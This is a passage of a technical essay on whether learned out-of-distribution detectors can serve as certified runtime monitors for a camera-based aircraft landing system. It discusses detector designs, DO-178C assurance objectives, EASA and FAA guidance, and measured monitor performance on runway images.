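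The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds as having one shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard test for this on their features, which failed it, and dropped the assumption. They scale each feature list to length 1, store the scaled features $z_i$ of all the training images, and measure the distance from a new image to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

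$$r_k(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}.$$

The detector rejects the image if $r_k$ is above the threshold. In one experiment $k$ was 50, and the store held 512 features for each of 50,000 images, or 25.6 million numbers. The detector has no fitted curve to check, so the question is which images belong in the store. With a $k$ of 50, one stray image in the store is not enough to make the detector accept a new one. But runway images come in long sequences of near-duplicates, so a single odd landing approach could supply all 50 neighbours.

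Henzinger and colleagues use boxes. They run the training images through the network, keep the features of those it classified correctly, sort them by class and divide each class into clusters. For every cluster they record the smallest and largest value of each feature:

$$l_i = \min_{x \in C}\phi_i(x), \qquad u_i = \max_{x \in C}\phi_i(x).$$

When the network predicts a class, the detector accepts the input if its features fall inside any box for that class. In a toy example, five training points give a box from 0 to 0.04 on one feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the other, so (0.03, 0.35) passes and (0.05, 0.35) does not. The detector uses no distance or separate threshold, although the developer can enlarge the boxes by a margin. An assurance engineer can use the fact that the detector never rejects an input from its own training set and that, with fixed clusters, more data can only widen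 the boxes. More data therefore reduces false alarms and can only increase missed detections. The drawback is that a single extreme image fixes each bound.

The third monitor in the runway study is a box detector of this kind, fitted to the features of correct detections. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* does not call it an out-of-distribution detector, because an unusual feature may come from a strange image or from a familiar image that the network misread. This ambiguity is partly useful in a safety monitor, which should catch misread images, but it makes the requirement awkward to write.

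### A distance calculation on two features

Suppose the network produces only two features, which are independent, have mean 0 and have variances of 1 and 0.25. There is one class, "runway". The squared distance is then

$$d^2 = \frac{\phi_1^2}{1} + \frac{\phi_2^2}{0.25} = \phi_1^2 + 4\phi_2^2.$$

The threshold can be set at 9.21, which 1% of normal images exceed if the features are Gaussian. Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square* lists this as the 1% critical value for two degrees of freedom.

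| Image | Features | Squared distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat unusual | (2, 1) | 4 + 4 = 8 | accept |
| Slightly more unusual | (2, 1.2) | 4 + 5.76 = 9.76 | reject |
| Fogged | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 | accept |

Separate checks at three standard deviations would have passed all three images, so the combined distance improves on them by catching the second. The fogged image matters most, because the network places it almost exactly at the centre of the normal data and the detector, working correctly, reports a very ordinary picture of a runway. A reviewer can check the detector's arithmetic in a minute, and exhaustive tests or a formal proof would be feasible for code this small, but none of these checks would explain why the network put fog at (0.3, 0.1).

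*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) discusses this effect as feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs into the region that familiar ones occupy. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) treats it as a certification problem and explains that nothing in training pushed the network to map such inputs elsewhere. The fog example here is invented, but it has a real parallel in Mahalanobis detectors, which often accept images that are entirely black or a single colour. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that such images barely activate the network, so their features are small, and in many networks small features get small distances whatever the picture shows. A camera might also deliver a black frame after certain failures.

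Both works on feature collapse look to a constraint on the network, which developers can encourage during training:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; d_F(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $d_I$ is the distance between two inputs, $d_F$ is the distance between their features, and $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. The left-hand inequality prevents collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have features that are far apart. But $d_I$ has to measure a difference in meaning, which a count of differing pixels can get wrong. Two photographs of one runway from slightly different angles can differ in most of their pixels, while a photograph of a taxiway in the right place might differ from either in fewer. A formula that measured the difference in meaning would provide most of what is needed to write a monitor by hand.

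Researchers usually compare detectors with the threshold $T$ set so that 95% of familiar images pass. On the approach considered earlier, that threshold would flag about 60 of the 1,200 images even if all of them were normal. In the two-feature example, a normal image exceeds $T$ with probability $e^{-T/2}$, so keeping that probability to the earlier limit of 8 × 10⁻⁷ requires a threshold of about 28. The detector would then accept (4, 1.7), which is four standard deviations out on one feature and more than three on the other.

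The figure of 28 also depends on the Gaussian curve being accurate far out in its tail, where there is hardly any data. Müller and Hein checked the tails in several large image classifiers. In one, the features behaved roughly as the formula assumes. In others, including a more accurate classifier, extreme values were much more common, so a threshold calculated this way would raise far more false alarms than the formula predicts. Their remedy, scaling the features to length 1 first, brought the networks that violated the assumption closer to it, but the assumption still did not hold. *MahaVar* (2026), a more recent variant, still starts from one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance.

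### A detector with its own network

A detector can also bring its own feature extractor. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, used a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of $\kappa$ numbers, $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards a faithful copy and also pushes the $z$ values towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The monitor keeps only the encoder and calculates

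$$\mathrm{conf}(z) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{\kappa} e^{-z_i^2/2}\Big)^{1/\kappa} = e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/(2\kappa)}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means an unfamiliar image. It is another form of the squared distance, computed without a covariance matrix or stored training images. Training has forced the features into the shape the calculation requires, so nearly everything learned is in the encoder.

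Byun and Rayadurgam built this monitor into a prototype system for taxiing an aircraft autonomously. It ran in real time with a moderate amount of computation. They show its score on four scenes: normal taxiing, the end of the runway, a stretch with skid marks, and the runway edge. The score roughly followed how common each kind of scene was in the training data, as the formula intends. This isn't quite what a safety engineer wants, because runway ends are rare in the data and aircraft still have to go there. Choosing a cut-off would require the evaluation that they left to future work.

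With longer lists, the formula can give an extreme outlier a more normal score than a typical training image. With $\kappa = 32$, a typical training image has $z_i^2$ averaging about 1 and scores 0.61, while an image whose first value is 5 and whose other values are all 0 scores 0.68. An engineer can find this kind of flaw on paper and fix it by also setting an upper limit on the score. The encoder is harder to inspect, and it may be large. To generate test images of handwritten digits for a classifier with 0.6 million parameters, the same researchers trained an autoencoder with 21.9 million.

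A detector can also learn the decision itself. Cheng and colleagues describe a detector whose final layers take in the classifier's features and output probabilities, along with the error in a reconstructed image. Its developers train those layers on familiar images and on images chosen to be unfamiliar, so its behaviour also depends on which unfamiliar images they include.

### Which parts would need assurance

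All of these go by the name of monitor, and they would give a certification team quite different work.

| Monitor | Where its features come from | Statistics taken from data | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ranges | Other sensors, through ordinary code | None | Twelve limits from the landing procedure |
| Fitted ranges | The image, through ordinary code | Four curves | Tail fraction, giving eight limits |
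| Feature statistics | Layers of the guarded network | Means and covariance, stored features, or boxes | Distance, or margin around the boxes |
| Separate autoencoder | Its own trained encoder | Almost none | Cut-off on the confidence score |

The table omits the switching logic because it hardly varies. The logic compares a number with a limit, perhaps counts consecutive flags, and disconnects the guidance. In every case it needs the monitor's full design assurance level, which avionics teams know how to provide. They would also have to specify what happens when the score is late, missing or not a valid number, which is routine work for them.

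For written ranges, the team has to assure the sensors and argue that the limits are right. For fitted ranges, it also has to assess the image collection, but the limits can still be written as eight lines in a requirements document, with the data as supporting evidence. In both cases, the data has no further influence once the limits are agreed.

When a detector uses feature statistics, most of the assurance problem lies in the layers of the guarded network that produce the features, because those layers must meet the detector's assurance level too. Retraining the network, even to fix a small fault, changes the features, so the team must recompute the statistics, reset the threshold and gather the evidence again. Müller and Hein's results suggest that changing the training recipe alone can determine whether the distance formula suits a network.

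A separate encoder avoids that coupling, since the guarded network can change without changing the detector. It also removes one obvious way for a single fault to make both fail. But the team then has to assure a second trained network at the higher of the two levels, and that network was trained to reconstruct images and regularize its codes, neither of which is a requirement about runways.

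## Level A evidence applied to a learned detector

The 71 objectives that DO-178C sets for level A concern the work that leads from the system's needs, through the design, to the code on the aircraft, including reviews and tests along the way. Hardly any concern how often the software gives the right answer. Developers can do much of this work for a learned detector. The serious gap is between the requirements and the trained parameters, and it already exists at level C.

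### Requirements and traceability

High-level requirements state what the software must do. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code from them. Developers have to show that each layer complies with the one above it. They also trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement, and they treat code that no requirement calls for as suspect.

Producing Level A evidence is ordinary work for much of a learned detector. The low-level requirements of the Mahalanobis detector can be the steps of its formula, which might take a hundred lines of code, with every line tracing to a step. The code that runs a separate encoder is longer, but it repeats a few kinds of arithmetic and is no harder in principle.

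The aircraft needs a detector that flags every image on which the network may misplace the runway by more than the permitted error. No particular mean, matrix or weight can be derived from that requirement. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for a network that detects runways. Nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light and weather, so developers collect images, perhaps millions, and assume that the data will complete the requirement. The problem is worse for a monitor of that network, because its requirement is largely about images that the collection lacks.

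An applicant might try to get round this by turning the numbers into requirements. Under DO-178C, a requirement that does not follow from the layer above is a derived requirement, and developers must pass it to the safety assessment. This works well for the simple range monitor, because a safety engineer can compare its lower limit of 2.2 degrees on the descent path with the approach procedure, and agree or object. An engineer who received 524,800 covariance entries could confirm that the file was intact but could check little else.

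DO-178C covers parameter data items, which are files of values that change what the software does without changing its code, and developers must verify that each value is correct. For a mean or a covariance matrix, a second team can recompute every entry from the stored training features, but this is evidence only that the arithmetic is correct. Network weights usually can't be checked even in this way. Training typically starts from random numbers and shuffles the images, so a second run gives different weights that work about as well, and there is no correct value to compare them with.

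Level D largely avoids the problem. It requires tests against the high-level requirements, but it doesn't require verified low-level requirements or a trace from them to the code, so a developer can treat a network as a closed box. Levels A, B and C require both the low-level requirements and the trace. Level A adds only nine objectives to those of level C, and they concern the target computer, whether engineers can verify the design and code, and how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For a learned detector, meeting level C would be harder than meeting those nine.

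### Full coverage from one image

Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. This measure, structural coverage, is a check on the tests. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

At level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. For example, if the monitor must disconnect the guidance when the score is over the limit or the camera reports a fault, but the programmer has typed "and" instead of "or", MC/DC requires a test in which only one of those conditions is true. The guidance would stay connected in that test, which would expose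 the error.

| Test | Score over limit | Camera fault | Required result | Result with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | stay connected | stay connected |
| 2 | yes | no | disconnect | stay connected |
| 3 | no | yes | disconnect | stay connected |
| 4 | yes | yes | disconnect | disconnect |

Tests 1 and 4 make each condition and the whole decision both true and false, which is enough for level B, but they don't expose the mistake. MC/DC requires tests 1, 2 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the score, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the camera fault, so each condition has to change the result on its own. Either test 2 or test 3 exposes the mistake. For a decision with $n$ independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least $n+1$ tests, while testing every combination needs $2^n$.

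This criterion is useful for the switching logic around a learned detector, which can meet it, but it has almost no value inside a network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. Many networks contain only one kind of decision, which passes on a neuron's value if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The code has that decision once, inside a loop, and almost any image will exercise both outcomes by making some neurons positive and others not.

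A detector with two neurons is enough to show what this hides. Suppose it reads the brightness of the left and right halves of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should score the difference between them. The correct network computes

$$s = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1),$$

but training has left the second neuron with a weight of 0.2 on $x_2$ instead of 1. The test image (3, 1) gives 2 from the first neuron and 0 from the second, for a score of 2, which is correct. The condition in the loop came out true once and false once, so MC/DC is complete after one test. The image (1, 3) should also score 2. It scores 0, and the detector accepts it as perfectly even.

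A stricter project could count each neuron's decision separately, which would require a test with the second neuron switched on, and that test would find this error. On a larger network, though, a modest set of images will switch nearly every neuron on and off, while the behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. A thousand such neurons have up to $2^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301}$. The project therefore loses the warning that coverage normally gives when software contains behaviour that nobody specified. Vidot and colleagues list the absence of unintended behaviour among the things that the usual activities cannot guarantee for a trained model.

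### Abnormal inputs and independent reviewers

DO-178C also requires robustness tests, in which engineers feed the software abnormal inputs and check that it responds safely. These tests are worth running on a detector's code because a single test can expose arithmetic that fails without raising an error. If an undefined division such as 0/0 corrupts one feature, the computer stores it as "not a number" (NaN), and the distance becomes NaN too. Under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, the comparison NaN > $T$ returns false. A detector written as "reject if the distance is above $T$" would therefore accept the image, while one written as "accept only if the distance is at or below $T$" would reject it.

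Abnormal values are easy to choose for the range monitor. With a roll limit of 10 degrees, an engineer tests 9.9, 10 and 10.1, then an absurd value, then a missing one. The requirement treats all values inside the limits alike, so a few tests can stand for the rest. Images do not fall into such classes. A detector that flags one photograph of fog may accept the next, and no requirement makes the two equivalent. Abnormal inputs are a secondary concern in most avionics software, but an out-of-distribution detector exists to detect them, so the evidence is weakest for its main task.

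At level A, someone other than the author must verify 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with five at level C. Nearly all of this independent verification is possible for a learned detector. A second team can review the code, relabel a sample of images, recompute the statistics and assemble test images the developers have never seen. The new test images are probably the most valuable part, because they guard against a detector tuned to its own test. However, the second team cannot interpret the weights, and using separate reviewers does not stop the detector and the network it monitors from failing on the same image.

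### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is the proposed substitute for tracing each weight to a requirement. Where developers cannot justify a weight, they justify the data and the training process that produced it. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, EASA also requires evidence that the trained model meets its requirements at a specified level of performance, works on new inputs and withstands disturbance.

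Engineers usually draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and the training, which makes a W. For the landing detector, the steps would be roughly as follows. The team writes the detector's requirements and describes the conditions in which it must work. It collects images, records where they came from, checks the labels, and splits them into separate training, validation and test sets. It chooses a design, trains the detector, and keeps enough records to trace each version to its data and training run. It then measures the frozen detector on the test set. In the second half of the W, the team converts the detector for the flight computer, applies DO-178C or DO-254 to the result, and tests it against the original requirements.

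Converting the trained detector to flight code needs its own evidence, because flight computers often use coarser arithmetic than the machines used for training. In the two-feature example from the previous section, with a threshold of 9.21, an image with features (2.1, 1.1) has a squared distance of 4.41 + 4.84 = 9.25, so the detector rejects it. If the flight version rounds features to the nearest quarter, the image becomes (2, 1), the squared distance falls to 8, and the detector accepts it. The trained detector and the flight code could each pass their own checks and still disagree on this image. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot verify agreement between the two on individual items and have to assess it after integration.

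EASA also wants developers to quantify how well a model will do on data that it has not seen. Vidot and colleagues give the usual form of such a guarantee. If $r$ is the true error rate and $\hat r$ the measured one, then

$$\Pr\big(|r - \hat r| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The easiest case is a frozen detector tested on $n$ fresh and independent images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its measured error rate is then within $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true rate, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is about 0.014, so if the measured false alarm rate is 1%, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. The limit derived earlier for needless go-arounds is 8 × 10⁻⁷ per image. Even if the detector made no errors in testing, and a sharper formula for that case were used, supporting this limit would take nearly four million independent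 images.

A guarantee of this kind holds only if future images come from the same source as the test images. That assumption is fair for false alarms, which happen on normal approaches, but wrong by definition for missed detections on unfamiliar images, which come from a different source. If the team adds fog, glare and snow to the test set, the guarantee extends only to that mixture. Learning assurance is therefore better suited to the guarded network, whose operating conditions the developers chose, than to a detector that must respond to everything outside them.

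For machine-learning components, unlike conventional software, EASA asks for measured reliability as well as an assurance level. The chosen metrics should give an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. A learned detector would therefore need both an assurance level and credible estimates of how often it misses detections and raises false alarms.

### Evidence about the finished model

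The FAA has doubts about relying so heavily on process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft industry standard for machine learning emphasises how developers build the model over evaluation of the model they deploy. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then demonstrate:

- how closely the output matches the expected output
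- the model's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error
- the statistical confidence in the output
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the whole domain of valid inputs

This is a sensible list, and an applicant could measure most of it for a runway network. Two of the items are difficult for a detector. It must assess images from outside the network's domain, so its own domain must be wider than the network's. Nobody has a description of that wider domain, so nobody can show that the data cover it. An applicant could reduce the problem by declaring a list of conditions that the detector must recognise, such as fog below a stated visibility or a dirty lens. The list would be testable, and the detector would receive credit only for those conditions.

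So far the FAA has applied its approach to a much easier case. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, proposed a function that recommends a cruise altitude, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose it as a low-criticality trial. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins first sent the FAA a white paper on the network's design, operating conditions, data, training and test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper, its instrument for settling new certification questions case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the assurance requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only a sub-component of the software. Cofer works at Collins, so this is the applicant's account.

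The case shows that the FAA will accept a new kind of evidence, but it is weak support for a learned detector. At level D the gap in traceability hardly matters, and Collins can compare the network with the conventional algorithm on as many inputs as it wants. A learned detector has no such reference, because no algorithm computes whether a photograph of a runway is unusual enough to be dangerous. If one existed, an engineer could use it as the monitor instead.

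### The limits in December 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting that August, describes Draft 7. Issue 1 would cover models that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt in service, but only up to level C, so developers could not use it for levels A and B. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aiming to publish in June 2026.

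ED-324 missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked use cases are due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that there is no agreement yet on initial guidance for levels A and B.

Under Issue 02 of the concept paper, EASA will at first accept only applications in which the learned constituents contain no items at level A or B. The paper is guidance, and the binding rules will come from rulemaking task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, make Issue 02 the basis of the work. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the training-industry press, EASA describes the proposal as deliberately setting boundaries, "for example by initially limiting the criticality level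 of AI systems". The proposal also rules out learning in service.

None of this is final. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. EASA mentioned no change to the bar on levels A and B in that announcement, or in September when it summarised its approach for Asia-Pacific regulators and told them that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

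*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the draft, describes a proposal to lower the required level by one step for AI shown to make operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If the final text keeps that exception, the proposal would not help a camera system that flies the aircraft to the runway.

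### What the limits leave of the four allocations

The four ways of assigning levels to the camera landing system fare very differently.

| Allocation | Learned parts | Under the present limits |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, wrong position catastrophic | network at A | closed |
| Detector guarding the network, catastrophic | detector at A, network at C | closed by the detector |
| Equal pair, catastrophic | both at B | closed by both |
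| Display only, wrong guidance hazardous | both at C | possibly open |

In the second row, the network is acceptable but the learned detector rules the arrangement out. Replacing the detector with a conventional monitor at level A would make the arrangement possible again, because the restriction applies to learned items. Another possible variant uses two conventional parts at level B to protect the aircraft, with the network as a third member at level C. A learned detector could be added there too, but the allocation would not depend on it.

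The last row uses two parts to guard against a hazardous condition so that each needs only level C, where a single part would need level B. EASA's concept paper also states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent is a bounded set of one or more models, and the data processing they need, that developers treat as a single entity for assurance. On a quick reading, the sentence seems to rule out the last row as well. Bezzecchi and colleagues paraphrase it broadly, as ruling out any credit or reduction for a learned component because it is a subset of a larger system.

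EASA applies ARP4754B down to the level of the constituent and forbids reductions only inside it. The next paragraph allows the safety analysis to give different levels to different constituents in one system. If the network and the detector are two constituents, the standard scheme can assign level C to each, and neither team then reduces its level further. If they form one constituent, it needs level B, which EASA will not accept. EASA's refusal therefore does not rule out the last row by itself, although an applicant would want EASA to confirm this reading before building anything.

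The boundary rules out many detectors. One that calculates its score from the network's own layers shares those layers with it, and it is hard to see how the two could be separate constituents. An autoencoder with its own encoder is easy to separate, but developers train it to reconstruct images, without labels. Draft 7 of ED-324 covers only supervised learning, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's guidance as concentrating on it too. A separate classifier trained on images that people have labelled as acceptable or not fits these limits best.

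It is also unclear whether ED-324 would cover an item in the last row. According to the slides, developers must still perform a functional hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if the outcome is higher than level C for an item. An item in the last row is at C, but a hazard assessment classifies the function, and a hazardous function is at B. The published text will have to specify whether the item's level or the function's level counts.

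Even if level C is granted, the reliability target is hard to demonstrate. A hazardous condition has a limit of about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. With one approach per hour, a team could try to meet it with a network that gives dangerous guidance on one approach in 100,000 and a detector that misses one such error in 100, provided the two fail independently. To support these rates at 95% confidence, the team needs about 300,000 independent approaches without a dangerous error, and about 300 dangerous errors that the detector caught without a miss. Collecting 300 real errors at the assumed rate would take about 30 million approaches, so the team would have to produce errors artificially and argue that they resemble real ones.

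### Caution about new methods, or something harder

The ceiling at level C probably reflects caution, since neither EASA nor the ED-324 committee has argued that a learned item at level A is impossible. EASA says it set the limit because operational experience with the guidance is limited and some demanding objectives at the highest levels lack accepted means of compliance. It promises to revisit the limit as experience grows. In its slides, the ED-324 committee explains the ceiling as a guard against "novelty uncertainties" and announces an Issue 2 that will cover more techniques. The FAA similarly plans to start with narrow functions at level D and expand as confidence grows.

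NASA's research supports the same conclusion. In *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, Neogi (2025) attributes high costs and delayed adoption to a lack of appropriate assurance methods, which is a fixable problem. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US technical report on work from 2021 to 2024, assessed verification methods and run-time assurance. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring.

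Aviation has adapted its standards before. DO-178C came with supplements that reinterpret its objectives for methods the 1992 edition had not anticipated, such as model-based development. MC/DC is a tool for finding gaps in tests, and its failure to produce meaningful figures for a learned detector does not show that the detector is unsafe. Engineers may invent a tool that works on this kind of software, and mathematical proof may replace some of the tests.

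Service experience alone will not lift the ceiling, however. The fleet in Rushby's reconstruction flies about 10⁷ hours in its lifetime. If a learned detector had no dangerous misses in all of those hours, the record would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate of such misses was below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That bound is some 300 times higher than the target for a catastrophic condition. The record would also say little about the detector, since most of those hours would contain no dangerous error for it to catch. Regulators can learn from experience whether the new guidance helps find developers' mistakes, but the evidence for level A has to come from better methods.

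A harder objection is that, on Rushby's account, level A work makes it more likely that the software is perfect, and a learned detector with a measured miss rate of 1% certainly is not. Developers can write the 1% into the requirement, and the detector can comply with it. But the level A work would show only that the detector misses no more often than the requirement allows, and the safety case would depend on the 1%, which was measured on test images that somebody chose. If the detector monitors a network that makes a catastrophic error on one approach in 100,000, a 1% miss rate leaves undetected catastrophic errors at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per approach, a hundred times too high.

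So the ceiling is provisional for learned components, and more experience and better tools may well raise it for many of them. A detector for unfamiliar images needs a requirement precise enough for engineers to tell whether the trained parameters comply with it. The closest thing available now is a declared list of conditions that the detector must recognise.

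## Whether the detector catches the failures it must

Assurance credit depends on fault coverage as well as the monitor's assurance level, so the applicant has to specify which faults the monitor must detect. For the range monitor, this can be as short as "a descent path outside 2.2 to 3.8 degrees". For an out-of-distribution detector, it is usually some version of "an image unlike the training data".

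### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

"Unlike the training data" describes an image, but the hazard comes from the network's output. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the two. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$ and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer, the model scope is the set of images that the network gets right:

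$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

An ideal safety monitor rejects every image the network misreads. An ideal out-of-distribution detector instead rejects every image that comes from a different source than the training data. It therefore raises a false alarm when the network reads an unfamiliar image correctly, and it misses the error when the network misreads a familiar one.

Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss. They simulated the detector using the known origin of every test image, and ran it with two network designs on 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Nine of the collections showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so every answer it gave on them was wrong. Even in those experiments, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median case, because those errors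 happened on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated versions of ordinary ones. The network still got many of those right, so errors on familiar images made up more of the total.

In service the share could be much larger, because unfamiliar images should be rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the network is wrong on half of those and on 0.1% of familiar images. A perfect out-of-distribution detector then misses

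$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.001}{0.999 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 0.5} \approx 67\%$$

of all errors. To bring that down to one error in 10,000, the network's error rate on familiar images would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A network that good would hardly need the detector on an ordinary day.

It is also unclear how much an image must differ from the training data to count as out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. We can't tell from those figures at which step the photographs left the training distribution. One precise definition would be that a set of images is out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value, but a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

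They recommend judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs, which changes the ranking. Of the six monitors they compared, the box detector of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of errors, although it did not stand out on the usual out-of-distribution measure. By the same standard, the landing system's monitor would have to reject every image on which the network misplaces a runway corner by more than the permitted error. Engineers can test this on images where they know the true corners. Meeting the requirement is far harder, because a monitor that always recognised such errors would need a fair idea of where the runway is.

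### Three monitors on one runway network

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* evaluates monitors this way on runway images. The researchers trained a small version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and added the three monitors described earlier: the position and attitude limits, the image-property check and the feature boxes. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each with one runway, covering 79 runways that did not appear in training.

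The network counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or marked something that did not match it. A match required the predicted and true rectangles to overlap by at least 70% of the area they cover together, so a rectangle of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than about 18% of its width. By this measure the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

| Monitor | Wrong output accepted | Wrong output rejected | Right output rejected | Share of errors caught | Share of images rejected |
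|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude limits | 15.6% | 4.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20.5% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19.1% |
| Feature boxes | 16.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 20% | 10.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 9.7% | 31.1% | 48% | 40.8% |

The three monitors together roughly halved the errors that got through, from 20.2% to 10.5% of images, but they also rejected correct network outputs on 31.1% of all images.

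The last two columns, which follow from the others, can be compared to see whether a monitor does better than chance. A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. The image-property monitor caught 20% of the errors by rejecting 19% of the images, which is hardly better than chance. The position and attitude limits did only slightly better. The feature boxes caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors by rejecting 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 18% of the images that all three accepted.

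Some of these results come from how the experiment was set up. The test set includes many images from outside the permitted approach path, which an airliner on an established approach would seldom leave. The network was small and was trained on runway images for only 20 rounds. The error count also includes missed runways, which lead to a harmless go-around in the landing scenario, so the figures do not show what share of the dangerous errors the monitors caught. Even allowing for this, the false alarms are a problem. The limit worked out earlier for needless go-arounds was below one in a million images, and the researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

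Their image-property monitor is meant for degraded images, so they also tested it on some. They applied five filters to the test set (brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise) at three strengths each, producing 33,180 images.

| Filter and strength | Network wrong | Errors caught by image properties | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 20% | 19% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 100% |
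| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 16% | 19% |
| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7% | 70% | 72% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 76% | 79% |
| Random noise, weak | 31.9% | 100% | nearly 100% |

Under medium defocus blur, the monitor caught every error by rejecting every image, including the 57.9% that the network had read correctly. This is defensible, since a crew should probably not rely on an out-of-focus camera. Under medium frosted blur, the network's error rate nearly doubled, but the monitor still rejected 19% of images, as it had with no filter. This is probably because frosted blur scrambles neighbouring pixels, which barely changes brightness, saturation or the amount of edges, whereas defocus blur smooths the edges away.

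The feature boxes, by contrast, were the best of the three on clean images, but under the strongest noise the network was wrong on 81.6% of images and the boxes caught only 6% of those errors. The boxes depend on the same network's features, which the noise had presumably distorted too.

An applicant could use results like these to claim coverage for named conditions. This monitor meets a requirement to reject medium or strong defocus blur, but in the first test it would fail a requirement to reject medium frosted blur. Nobody would have found the weakness to frosted blur without thinking to test for that condition.

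### Whether a better detector could close the gap

The research literature contains more elaborate monitors than these. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that refinement will not solve the problem for detectors built on a network trained only on familiar data, because such a network can give unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones (the feature collapse described earlier). For example, airports paint large crosses on closed runways, and a network that never saw a closed runway in training may give it the same features as an open one.

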